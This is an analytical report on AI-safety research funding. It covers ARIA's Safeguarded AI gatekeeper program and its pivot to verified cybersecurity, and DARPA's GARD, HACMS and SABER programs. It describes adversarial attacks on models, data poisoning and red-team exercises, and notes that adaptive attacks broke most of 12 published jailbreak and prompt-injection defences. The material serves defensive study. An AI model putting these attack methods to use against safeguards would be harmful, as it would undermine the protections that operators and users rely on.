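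A real grid is far too complex for anyone to guess a formula like this. For such systems, an AI might train a neural network to serve as the certificate. Real specifications are also subtler. In Dalrymple's example, the limit is again 1 in 10,000, but harm counts only if it would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. If a storm would have blacked out the island anyway, the blackout wouldn't count against the AI.

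### Whether the model fits the world

The main objection to the gatekeeper is that a proof is reliable only if its model of the world is accurate. Suppose the battery loses charge in 40% of hours, not the 33% the model assumes. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the chance of a blackout is (2/3)^14, or about 1 in 290, more than thirty times the limit. Calm weather also tends to last for days. If one bad hour makes the next more likely, the risk could be much higher still.

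Andrew Dickson made a broad version of this case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He expected, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's real-world behaviour over short periods. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in an online review of safety research, notes that the approach requires researchers to solve "ontology", the problem of deciding what kinds of things a model should contain. Researchers can measure a battery's charge, for example, but have no agreed variable for whether an AI has manipulated someone.

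Supporters of the approach accept that the guarantee depends on the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Nora Ammann, sets out the general framework, which includes an explicit world model. People can at least inspect and dispute explicit assumptions, which they can't easily do with assumptions inside a neural network.

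In his thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple also proposed ways to limit the damage from a wrong model. One is to require a proof that holds for a range of possibilities. The island's modellers might say only that the chance of losing charge in any hour is at most 40%, whatever has happened before. A score of (2/3)^m then works as a certificate, but the battery has to start with 23 units instead of 14. The islanders still depend on having chosen the right range. If the true figure were 45%, the risk from 23 units would be about 1 in 100.

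Another safeguard is to compare the grid with the model while the AI is running, and to switch to a simpler backup controller if they diverge. In one version, the AI may take an action only if the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. On the island, the backup might cut off the factories. Monitoring would catch a large error quickly but take longer to catch a small one. With one reading an hour, the operators would need about two weeks of data to have an 80% chance of noticing that the figure was 40% and not 33%, if they accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm.

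These replies are fairly convincing for a power grid, which engineers already measure closely, but much weaker for an AI that advises ministers or does open-ended research. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications partly reflect this weakness. He wanted areas in which scientists already understood the main mechanisms and could measure them, and in which small disturbances didn't make the future unpredictable. The uses of advanced AI that people fear most would fail at least one of these criteria.

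### The original plan

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas and designed each to refute a common objection to the idea. The first, Scaffolding (TA1), addressed the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Mathematicians would design a common language for world models, specifications and certificates, and software teams would then build a database, a proof checker and an interface for it.

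Machine Learning (TA2) addressed the claim that provably safe AI couldn't compete with ordinary AI. A single organisation would adapt frontier models to the new language and train a controller that was safer and performed better than existing ones, at least in simulation. Applications (TA3) addressed the claim that nobody would use such systems. Teams would develop products for ARIA in areas such as energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare, and at least one organisation would put one into everyday use.

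The areas depended heavily on each other. Under ARIA's June 2025 schedule, the theorists would hand over a full definition of the language in September 2026, and the software teams would finish implementing it a year later. The machine-learning organisation would then take over maintenance of the code. Dalrymple thought that success in any one area would be valuable, but that only success in all three would show a path to safe advanced AI.

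His largest ambition was to get rival developers to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Based on a simplified game-theory model, he thought they might agree if they had to wait less than 15 years and guaranteed systems could capture more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. If the program could persuade the world that both conditions were achievable, the gatekeeper would protect people from far more AI systems than ARIA could fund.

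### How the plan changed

In June 2025, ARIA invited applications for the £18 million machine-learning award. The winner had to be a British non-profit with strong security, because it would keep frontier AI contained and use it to produce narrower systems with proofs of safety. It also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. An application could run to 50 pages, with up to 40 on the organisation and 10 on technical questions. Applicants had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did the job, then predict how much two years of their own work and of general AI progress would improve on that.

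Dalrymple soon decided that general progress in AI would supply many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, he said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed the same across the last four or five of them. Dalrymple told Ammann, then the program's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select none of the applicants. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call.

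He gave no date for these conversations, but said that applications were close to closing, and the deadline was 1 October. He also said it hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so late, which is surprising given how much freedom an ARIA director has. Evidently a formal process is somewhat hard to stop once it has started, even at an agency that prides itself on having little formal process.

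ARIA next cut back the applications work. In early 2026, it dropped the planned second call for cyber-physical projects, in which software controls physical equipment. Dalrymple had hoped to offer people a much safer way of using powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This would reduce the danger most if the riskiest models were kept secure, since anyone who can download a model can run it without a gatekeeper. ARIA had thought developers might withhold such models, but now concluded that they wouldn't. Existing application projects could continue to their scheduled end.

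By the end of April, Ammann had replaced Dalrymple, who had led the program for almost three years. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) gives three years as the usual length of a first appointment, so the timing was unremarkable.

Her new thesis for ARIA followed in May. She said she made the changes because AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The program would therefore stop trying to build that agreement and work on making society more resilient. It now aims to produce open tools that let many AI agents, supervised by a few people, prove that software and other systems behave as they should. She moved the £18 million into these tools and renamed the first area Tooling. Applications became TA2, so that label refers to different areas in documents from before and after the change.

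The tools are supposed to suit AI agents better than existing proof software, which was designed for people. Each agent would work on its own copy of a shared database and try different lines of proof in parallel. The database would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof, and would also record dead ends. People would spend their time on the specifications and assumptions, where a mistake would otherwise go unnoticed.

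Cybersecurity is the first application. In its May 2026 call, ARIA argued that attacks through code alone exploit a limited and describable set of behaviours, so a proof can rule out whole classes of attack. It offered £20 million and expected to hire three to six "blue teams" to build and verify software, plus an independent red team to attack it. By October it had chosen eight projects, worth £22 million.

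Each eight-week sprint has six weeks of building and proving, a week of attacks and a week for choosing the next target. A red team carries out the attacks because a proof covers only what is in the specification, and an attacker may find something missing from it. ARIA expects a team to spend up to £200,000 on computing per sprint. Eight sprints fit between September 2026 and November 2027, so computing could take £1.6 million, around half of a typical blue team's award.

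### What the program has produced

With about a year to go, Safeguarded AI has produced a good deal of theory and preparatory work, and very little that anyone uses.

| Part | Who does the work | Results so far | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 projects | Mathematical research | A single agreed definition of the languages |
| Tools | Software teams, from a £14.2 million call | A toolkit that teams are building and testing | A finished version that outsiders adopt |
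| Law, governance and social choice | Six teams | Research on how to set and enforce specifications | Procedures that institutions use |
| Early applications | Nine teams | Interviews, data and models of particular industries | AI with safety guarantees in everyday use |
| Cybersecurity | Eight projects, £22 million | None announced | Verified software that withstands attack |

The theorists' main task was to produce one dissertation-length definition of the common languages. Their projects range from ways of combining probabilistic models to certificates for systems that change over time, according to ARIA. In her thesis, Ammann cites an April 2026 paper by two of them, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, about building a stability proof for a large system out of proofs for its parts. A grid operator would need something like this, since nobody can analyse a national grid in one piece. In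 September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed the common definition as an "intended output". By then, at least seven of the 22 projects had closed and at least eleven were active. ARIA doesn't say on that page whether any had closed early.

Someone will need to take responsibility for maintaining the tools. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists the call for them, which opened in February 2025 and was meant for three to six teams. The original schedule had the machine-learning organisation maintaining the code, but ARIA cancelled that organisation before it was set up. Ammann's thesis lists the tools' maintenance, documentation and governance among the problems she hasn't solved.

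The six teams on law and governance study questions that no proof can answer. A group at Warwick, for example, is working on how to combine different people's preferences about safety into one specification, and another project is on AI that follows the law (ARIA lists all six). On the island, even with perfect verification tools, someone would still have to decide whether one blackout in 10,000 is acceptable and whose factory loses power first.

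The nine application teams have learned what particular industries might want. Oxford leads two of the teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA gives the most detail about HASH, which has conducted interviews and modelled drug supply chains. This is useful groundwork, and HASH is now working with industrial partners, but its models are not yet an AI that can run a supply chain safely.

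The published sums are also hard to reconcile. The £14.2 million for tools, the £18 million that Ammann moved to them and the £22 million for cybersecurity add up to £54.2 million. That would leave less than £5 million of the £59 million for 37 projects on theory, governance and early applications. Those projects may have cost very little, or the tools may not have received both sums in full. A funder that moves money this freely should publish a new breakdown each time it does so.

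### Good judgment or a failed forecast

The cancellation of the machine-learning award is a strong argument for giving managers discretion. Dalrymple stopped nearly a third of the program's budget from going to work he no longer thought worthwhile. This took a few conversations, and ARIA hadn't yet promised the money to anyone. A funder with a stricter process would probably have read the applications, interviewed the best teams and picked a winner, as its process required. It would then have been supporting a new organisation with staff, a board and a strong interest in continuing.

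The new use of the money also made sense. If general models are learning to write proofs, a specialised proof-writing model loses its value and a good proof checker becomes more useful. ARIA may have avoided what happened to Joshua Elliott's DARPA program, which spent four years on methods that a language model then matched at the first attempt.

Moving quickly had a downside, mostly for applicants. At one or two people per team, the first-phase proposals that ARIA (2025) had offered to fund came to up to about three person-years of work. Other applicants were preparing proposals without that funding, and some had presumably asked outside funders for conditional promises. ARIA could have spared them this work by thinking harder before it opened the call. Dalrymple based his decision on a year of surprising models, and about half of that year had passed by June.

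A less flattering account is that the program's founding forecast was wrong and that the program narrowed its safety aim in response. The 2024 plan was about what a powerful AI would be allowed to do in the world, while the 2026 plan is mainly about whether software and machines are correct. These problems overlap, since secure software makes it harder for a hostile AI to escape or to attack a power station. But proving that a firewall has no exploitable bugs does not show what aims the AI on either side of it has. Ammann acknowledges in her thesis that the value of the approach depends partly on how aligned and reliable AI models turn out to be, and she lists whether they will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030" as an open question. The program once hoped to make dangerous AI usable, but it now relies to some extent on other people's alignment research.

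The switch to software also avoids the hardest objection to the original idea, which is that people may not be able to model the world accurately enough. A world model for a program can be nearly exact, because it describes code that engineers wrote running on chips that engineers designed. Errors remain possible, and some attacks exploit the chips, but the model doesn't have to cover anything as hard to predict as the weather. Even if all the cybersecurity projects succeed, we still won't know whether people can write good enough models of grids, hospitals or societies. The second call for cyber-physical applications was the part of the program most likely to show whether they can.

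ARIA's reason for dropping that call is weaker than its reason for cancelling the machine-learning award. The spread of powerful models undermines the hope that a gatekeeper could protect the whole world, but it doesn't reduce the value of a grid controller with a safety guarantee, and grid operators will want AI whether or not criminals have it too. The better argument is that software security is more urgent, because AI models are already finding serious flaws in widely used software. Software teams also learn from their mistakes in weeks, while a hospital or a grid operator might take years to approve a trial. With less than two years left, ARIA had a reasonable case for choosing the area where it could finish something.

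Both accounts are therefore partly right. Dalrymple and ARIA used their discretion well on the machine-learning award, and more debatably on the applications. Neither decision helped establish the original claim, which the program has mostly stopped testing. The general risk of letting managers change goals is that a program can always adopt one it is likely to meet, and so never fail. In 2028 it would be easy to judge Safeguarded AI only by its 2026 plan, but ARIA at least keeps the first thesis online, so anyone can also judge the program against that.

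### Proofs that others would write anyway

ARIA says its programs should pursue work that is unlikely to happen without the agency. The machine-learning award failed this test, and the new cybersecurity projects have to pass it.

Writing proofs about software used to be slow. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has 9,300 lines of code and took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI has changed this quickly. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter encouraging people to apply, adds that the Lean Focused Research Organization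 used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on virtually every computer. The new version came with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

Other people will therefore probably prove a lot of software correct whether or not ARIA pays for it. If ARIA's teams spend their £22 million on proofs that others would soon have produced with general-purpose models, the additional benefit will be small.

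These results still leave plenty to do. The benchmark gave the models finished specifications, which teams working on real systems have to write first. The property proved for zlib concerns files that the library compressed, and by itself it doesn't rule out problems caused by a malformed file from an attacker. ARIA's call covers harder targets, such as firewalls for critical infrastructure, software that isolates AI systems, and the proof checkers themselves, where an error could let through any number of false proofs. Work on chips is also less likely to happen without ARIA's funding, since the only description of a processor's behaviour is often a manual hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that no one notices until two manufacturers interpret them differently.

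The red team may be the part of the program least likely to exist without ARIA. As with interpretability tools, companies have little reason to pay outsiders to show that their assurances are wrong. In her letter Ammann concedes that "a proof is only as strong as the specification it checks against", and that getting specifications right for real systems is still hard. A public record of verified software that attackers broke, with the mistaken assumption in each case, would help everyone who writes specifications. ARIA could create this record by publishing the red team's reports from the sprints once the flaws were fixed.

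ARIA could measure additionality during the week that teams set aside for choosing a new target. Someone outside the team would give the proposed target to the best available model, with a fixed budget of perhaps £10,000, and see how far it got. If the model reached the target, the team should choose a harder one. DARPA's HACMS program, which showed a decade ago that verified software can resist expert attackers, didn't need this check because no machine at the time could have done the work.

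### When to stop, change or continue

The decision about the £18 million suggests a rule that any funder could use. Let V be the value of a result, and compare the chance of getting it with the program and without it:

gain from continuing = (chance with − chance without) × V − remaining cost

Suppose a result is worth £100 million, the program would raise the chance of getting it from 10% to 60%, and £18 million remains to be spent. Ignoring money already spent, the expected gain from continuing is £50 million minus £18 million, or £32 million. A year later, better AI models have raised the chance of success to 80% with the program and 70% without it. Continuing now has an expected gain of £10 million minus £18 million, a loss of £8 million. The funder should therefore stop the program, even though it is more likely to succeed than before.

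Milestones alone would not reveal this, since a team in that position would be passing all of them. The chance of success without the program is harder to estimate than the chance with it, but a manager can watch for signs. The clearest is that off-the-shelf models are closing the gap on the program's own test problems. Dalrymple noticed another when he found that he would rather fund nobody than the best applicant. One impressive model release is poor evidence, and a funder who reacts to each one will end good projects along with bad ones, so it is better to look for a trend across four or five models.

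A failed assumption is a reason to change a program rather than stop it if some of the work doesn't depend on that assumption. It made sense to keep ARIA's proof tools because they are useful whether or not developers release dangerous models. The gatekeeper's political purpose, however, did depend on developers' release decisions. Managers who write down their assumptions at the start should also note which parts of the program depend on each one and what evidence would refute it.

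Slow progress alone doesn't justify stopping a program, particularly in theoretical research, which may take several years to produce anything that works. A program should continue if its teams stay well ahead of what general models can do, if red teams have to work harder to break each new system, or if someone outside the program has begun to rely on the results. If none of these is true after a year or two, the manager should have to argue for more money as though the program were new.

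Some changes are so large that they create a different program. A simple test is whether success under the new goal would settle the original question. For Safeguarded AI it wouldn't, so ARIA should publish a short verdict on the 2024 claims, written by someone other than the director, alongside whatever it says about cybersecurity. At the moment the verdict would be that nobody has shown whether experts can write world models good enough for a gatekeeper, or whether a provably safe controller can outperform an ordinary one.

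The program ends in late 2027, which forces some of these decisions. Ammann has asked whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027, perhaps for work beyond cybersecurity. ARIA's current projects need at least ten months and have to finish by the end of November 2027, so a team that started after January would have too little time. Returning to power grids or hospitals would require an extension or a new program.

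## Getting the results used: DARPA's work on adversarial robustness and verified software

A research program can pass its final test and its results can still go unused. When the program ends, the agency stops paying the teams, the manager usually leaves, and the software starts to go out of date as the libraries it relies on change. Another organisation, often one that had no part in the research, then has to pay for upkeep.

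Two DARPA programs had opposite problems at this step. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) tried to protect AI models from deceptive inputs. It found an official user in the Pentagon but did not produce the guaranteed protection it was named for. HACMS used mathematical proofs to secure a helicopter's software, and the helicopter then withstood attacks by expert hackers while in flight. Eight years later, DARPA was still trying to persuade the armed forces to adopt the method.

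### What GARD set out to do

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The change is often too small for a person to notice. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. Hava Siegelmann, the first manager of GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), said there that machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived".

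GARD covered attacks that assume different levels of access to a model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send it inputs and watch the outputs. In a blind attack, the attacker can't test inputs on the model and has to hope that one which fools a similar model will fool this one too. GARD also covered poisoned training data and physical attacks such as stickers on signs.

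One of the most promising defences in 2019 was robust training. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make a model's average loss, or error, as small as possible. Robust training assumes that an attacker will change each input x by some amount δ, no larger than a limit ε, and looks for the parameters that do best against the most damaging change:

minimise over θ the average of: max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

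Here f_θ is the model, y is the correct answer and L is the loss.

Suppose a model recognises stop signs by measuring their outline and texture. It multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results, and a total above zero means "stop sign". A real sign measures 1 for outline and 0.2 for texture, and an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.3. With weights of 1 for outline and 10 for texture, the total is 3, but the worst attack cuts it to −0.3 and the model misses the sign. With weights of 2 and 0, the total is 2, and the model still recognises the sign under the worst attack, which cuts the total to 1.4. If a higher total on real stop signs means a lower loss, the weights 1 and 10 give the lower loss in ordinary training, and 2 and 0 give the lower loss in robust training.

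Robust training protects the model only against changes up to ε, so someone who covers part of the sign and shifts the outline measurement by 1.1 will defeat it too. DARPA acknowledged in GARD's solicitation that robust training was slow and protected only against the kind of change that its designers had chosen in advance.

The program therefore had three aims. Theorists would work out what makes a model easy or hard to deceive. Other teams would build defences that worked against broad categories of attack, including any published during the program. A separate team would build a realistic testbed for images, sound and video, with at least one test in the physical world in each phase.

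Unlike Explainable AI, GARD had numerical targets. The main one was for the share of lost accuracy that a defence recovered. If a model is right 90% of the time normally, 10% under attack, and 70% under attack with the defence, the defence has recovered 60 of the 80 lost percentage points, or 0.75. For images, the target rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.95 in the last.

By the end of the programme, defences were also supposed to recover three times as many points as an existing defence on images, and a hundred times as many on sound and video. A defence can't recover more than the 80 points that the attack took away, so it could meet the hundredfold target only if the existing defence recovered less than one point. This shows how hard it is to set targets in a young field. DARPA doesn't appear to have published a final comparison of GARD's results with these targets.

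### What came of the three aims

Some of the most useful theory showed the limits of defences. In randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed in 2019, a classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and the most common label becomes the answer. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no attack below a certain size can change the answer. But Aounon Kumar and colleagues at the University of Maryland, where DARPA was funding work on deceptive inputs, proved in 2020 that this guarantee weakens as pictures get larger. If the attacker can alter every pixel a little, quadrupling the number of pixels roughly halves the largest change the method can rule out.

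Another Maryland group came closer to a general defence. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi trained classifiers against changes that would be hard for people to see, as estimated by a neural network, instead of using a fixed limit on each pixel. They then tested the classifiers on five attacks they had not used in training. When a picture counted as correct only if the classifier withstood all five attacks, their model was more than twice as accurate as the next best. This is real progress towards GARD's second aim, but the score it improved on was poor, and the method is still far from guaranteeing robustness.

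The testbed work produced the most widely available results. Two Six Technologies built the central platform, Armory, which runs attacks against a defence under repeatable conditions. Armory takes its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). GARD expanded ART, but IBM started it in 2018 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, according to VentureBeat. A dataset called APRICOT lets researchers test object detectors against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that make a detector miss or misidentify objects.

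Google contributed a set of defences that its researchers knew were broken. Bruce Draper, by then GARD's manager, told DARPA in 2021 that people could practise on them and learn to find the faults in their own work. Researchers often believed a defence would stop many kinds of attack, then found that a minor variation defeated it. Draper said the goal was to "raise the bar on existing evaluation efforts", a more modest aim than making models impossible to deceive.

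### The handover to the Pentagon

In 2024, Matt Turek of DARPA announced that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon had set up in 2022 to spread AI through the armed forces. He told DefenseScoop that the CDAO was a natural partner because it could share tools across the Defense Department. DARPA could not have planned for this user when GARD began, because the office did not exist yet. DARPA had also excluded military systems and datasets from GARD's scope, so someone still had to adapt the tools to military use.

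The CDAO paid for that through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) program. According to Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy*, the company copied Armory's code and began rewriting it for JATIC in 2023, while GARD was still running. It kept the new version on a closed server until the CDAO had decided how to handle open-source software, then planned to release it publicly under the same permissive MIT licence as before. The original version was archived in 2024. Because the same company did the research and the adaptation, with no gap between the contracts, very little knowledge should have been lost.

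IBM's toolbox, ART, took a similar route to the Pentagon. *Introduction to HEART* describes a selection of ART's methods for Pentagon testers, with guides and an interface for people who write little code. Two years before the handover, *GARD* (2022), from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), had already pointed readers to the tools.

There is less evidence of actual use. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, a page of statistics on the new Armory, recorded 61 downloads in a month and three people contributing code over a year. Those figures may exclude military users who get the software from JATIC's own server. ART is downloaded far more often. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counted about 27,700 downloads in 30 days in mid-2026 and 1.9 million in total, although automated systems account for some of them. Neither page's figures show whether anyone used the software to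 find and fix a weakness.

Both tools have had some maintenance. As of mid-2026, ART's latest version was 1.20.1, released in July 2025, but the Armory page listed version 1.15.1 as a dependency. Such gaps widen when few people are paid to maintain the software. The new Armory focused on attacks against finished models and left poisoning for a later release, whereas DARPA had required the original testbed to handle both.

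JATIC was still listed in CDAO's *Analytic Tools* in July 2026, but the office that hosts it has less standing than before. The CDAO used to report to the deputy secretary of defence and now comes under the department's chief technology officer. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), some analysts feared that the move would bury the office's AI work, while Andrew Mapes, one of its leaders, said it had helped the office move faster. Either way, a program that hands everything to one office is exposed when that office is reorganised.

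### Whether the guarantees arrived

They did not, at least in the general form that Siegelmann described. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained an image classifier that kept 74% accuracy under a standard set of attacks, then a record on a widely studied set of tiny pictures. Ordinary classifiers get nearly all of those pictures right without an attack. If an undefended model scores 95% normally and 0% under attack, 74% corresponds to about 0.78 on GARD's scale, short of the 0.95 that DARPA wanted on larger and harder images. Bartoldson's team also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90% even with bigger models and more data.

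The pattern Draper described in 2021 has since appeared in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

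DARPA's description of its next program, *SABER*, calls the security risks of AI on the battlefield "largely unknown", partly because researchers had tested most attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. A patch that fools a detector indoors may fail in glare, in rain or from the wrong angle. The weaknesses GARD studied may therefore be less dangerous in practice than they look, but they could be more dangerous if an enemy finds ways to combine them with hacking and jamming.

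SABER pays people to find out by attacking. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a government red team will spend nine months trying to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, then nine months trying to make drones fail their missions. It gets no passwords or model weights in advance. The score for its methods is

1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

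where P is the share of normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% during each exercise. With equal weights, a team could manage that by cutting T from 0.6 to 0.3 and C from 0.7 to 0.4 while P stayed at 0.8, so a better score need not mean a more damaging attack.

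SABER reserves its last two months for packaging the results for their users, a more explicit plan than GARD had. Contracts were slow to arrive, however. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems won $3.9 million in February 2026, eleven months after the solicitation. Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million award in May. Some of the work will be secret. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also confirms that language models are outside the program's scope, so SABER will reveal little about frontier models.

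### HACMS and the helicopter

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) started in 2012, and its teams set out to prove that certain attacks on a vehicle's software could not work. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the program's design from its managers' point of view. Researchers developed each technique on an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing then applied it to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA hired professional hackers as a red team and gave them the source code, the design documents and six weeks for each round. They could attack only remotely, and DARPA assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

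| Test | What the red team could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Attack the original vehicles | It took over the quadcopter in flight and could have crashed or diverted the helicopter |
| End of phase 1 | Attack the rebuilt quadcopter by radio | It could not break in |
| End of phase 2 | Also run any code it liked on the part of the computer that handled the camera | It destroyed the camera software but could not affect the flight |
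| February 2017 | Attack the helicopter in flight through rogue camera software and an infected USB stick | It compromised some subsystems, and the helicopter flew its course |

DARPA says two test pilots were aboard for the last test. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the safety pilot never touched the controls.

The teams verified only some of the software on board. They ran the rest on top of the verified seL4 microkernel and used it to isolate the parts they couldn't trust, such as the camera software, so that an attacker who took over the camera gained access to nothing else. The flight-critical parts needed much more care, and on the quadcopter the teams proved that the software would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials.

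This explains much of the difference from GARD. Engineers can define exactly what a properly authenticated message is, but nobody can define exactly which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, so robust training has to use a limit like ε instead.

The guarantees still depended on assumptions. Fisher and colleagues report that a researcher found 325 bugs in C compilers, the programs that translate C code for a processor. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but they were in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware, which the proof did not cover. The argument connecting the separate proofs to the security of the whole helicopter also remained informal.

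### Eight years of looking for users

*DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, February 2025) reported that DARPA officials were urging military project managers to use the agency's verification tools. Some tools had reached military programs, but adoption was limited. Kathleen Fisher, who had started HACMS and by then ran DARPA's information office, said the Defense Department suffered from "learned helplessness" about software flaws and spent billions of dollars fixing them after attacks.

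Fisher and her co-authors had foreseen most of the obstacles in 2017. Verification took extra time and needed rare skills, and a 2006 study had estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 experts worldwide. Software companies also seldom paid for the damage their bugs caused. The managers hoped that the armed forces would start requiring proofs in their contracts, which would make it worthwhile for companies to learn the methods and then use them in products such as pacemakers. Judging by Fisher's appeal eight years later, few contracts required them.

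HACMS teams had contact with users, but that did not ensure that their methods were adopted. Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, and HACMS teams ran studies with military projects on ground robots, ships' control systems and satellites, which showed that the methods could work elsewhere. After a study, though, a project office still has to find the money and time to adopt the methods, and it may get little credit for preventing an attack.

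DARPA has since started paying part of that cost. Its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes 24-month projects, jointly funded with the armed services, that measure what it costs to add verified software to equipment already in service. The Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone for its project in June 2025, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). The Army has tried the tools on its MRZR light vehicle, and the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* reports that a red team hacked the vehicle but couldn't make it do anything its operator had not approved.

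Simpler tools may spread faster. DARPA says NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the US National Archives already use tools from its later programs. Some of these tools automatically generate secure parsers, the code that reads incoming files. Fisher and her co-authors give a similar example from Facebook, where a checker examined each change to the code in under ten minutes. It proved only that a few kinds of bug were absent, but programmers could use it without learning to write proofs.

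### What to arrange before a program ends

The user should be involved while the teams can still change what they are building. GARD's overlap with JATIC allowed this for about a year. HACMS had Boeing from the start, but Boeing builds what its customers order, so the program also needed a buyer willing to ask for proofs. A manager could require a prospective user to run an early version on one of its own systems by the middle of the program, and to state in writing what result would persuade it to adopt the tool. If no organisation will spend a few weeks of staff time on a free trial, probably none will pay for the finished product.

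Maintaining software costs little compared with research. If three engineers cost $300,000 a year each, 5% of GARD's lowest likely cost of $63 million would pay them for three and a half years. The manager should set this money aside at the start, because by the last year the teams will have good reasons to spend it on one more experiment. It should also go to someone with a lasting interest in the software. ARIA has yet to work out who that would be for its verification tools.

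An open licence protects users if the maintainer loses interest. It let Two Six reuse Armory freely, and it let outside researchers benefit from TrojAI's public datasets without a formal handover. But an open licence doesn't provide funding to fix something like the Explainable AI toolkit. Secret or export-controlled work may not qualify for an open licence, and releasing a tool for attacking AI systems requires more caution than releasing one for defending them.

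Expertise is harder to hand over than code, so the best arrangement is probably to have the user's engineers do some of the work, as Boeing's did, and to keep a few researchers available for a year afterwards to answer questions. A follow-on budget can pay for this. The jointly funded projects to use HACMS's methods on military equipment did not come until 2025, a delay long enough for companies to lose the people who had learned the methods.

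### Users for safety work that no agency buys

DARPA can at least look for users inside its own department. A foundation that funds a method for detecting hidden goals in a frontier model has no in-house users, and only a few companies could apply the method to the models that matter most.

AI companies are the obvious users of a new defence. Google researchers worked on some of GARD's algorithms, so people at one large developer already understood them when the program ended. A company will readily adopt a defence that is cheap and stops attacks its customers complain about. It has less reason to adopt a test that might delay a release and that its competitors may skip. A funder could ask several companies to agree to a trial before any of them can tell whose model will do badly.

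Regulators can make adoption compulsory. Fisher and her co-authors expected that some industries would never pay for full verification unless regulation, liability or insurance required it. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to guard, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. But a legal requirement protects systems only as well as the test used to enforce it. Under a rule that models must withstand already published attacks, regulators could have approved many of the 12 language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. Regulators therefore need a budget for people who keep inventing new attacks, and a safety program could train those people and leave them its tools.

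Standards bodies are slower and can't force anyone to comply, but they give buyers, insurers and courts the same written test to refer to. NIST, one such body, already had staff who knew how TrojAI's tests worked and where they failed. Standards work well for procedures, such as how much access a red team should have and how it should report what it finds, but poorly for defences that attackers may break next year.

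A manager can approach all of these organisations before writing the solicitation. If none will name a participant, the program may still be worth funding as basic research, but the manager should stop promising a handover and judge the program by its findings.
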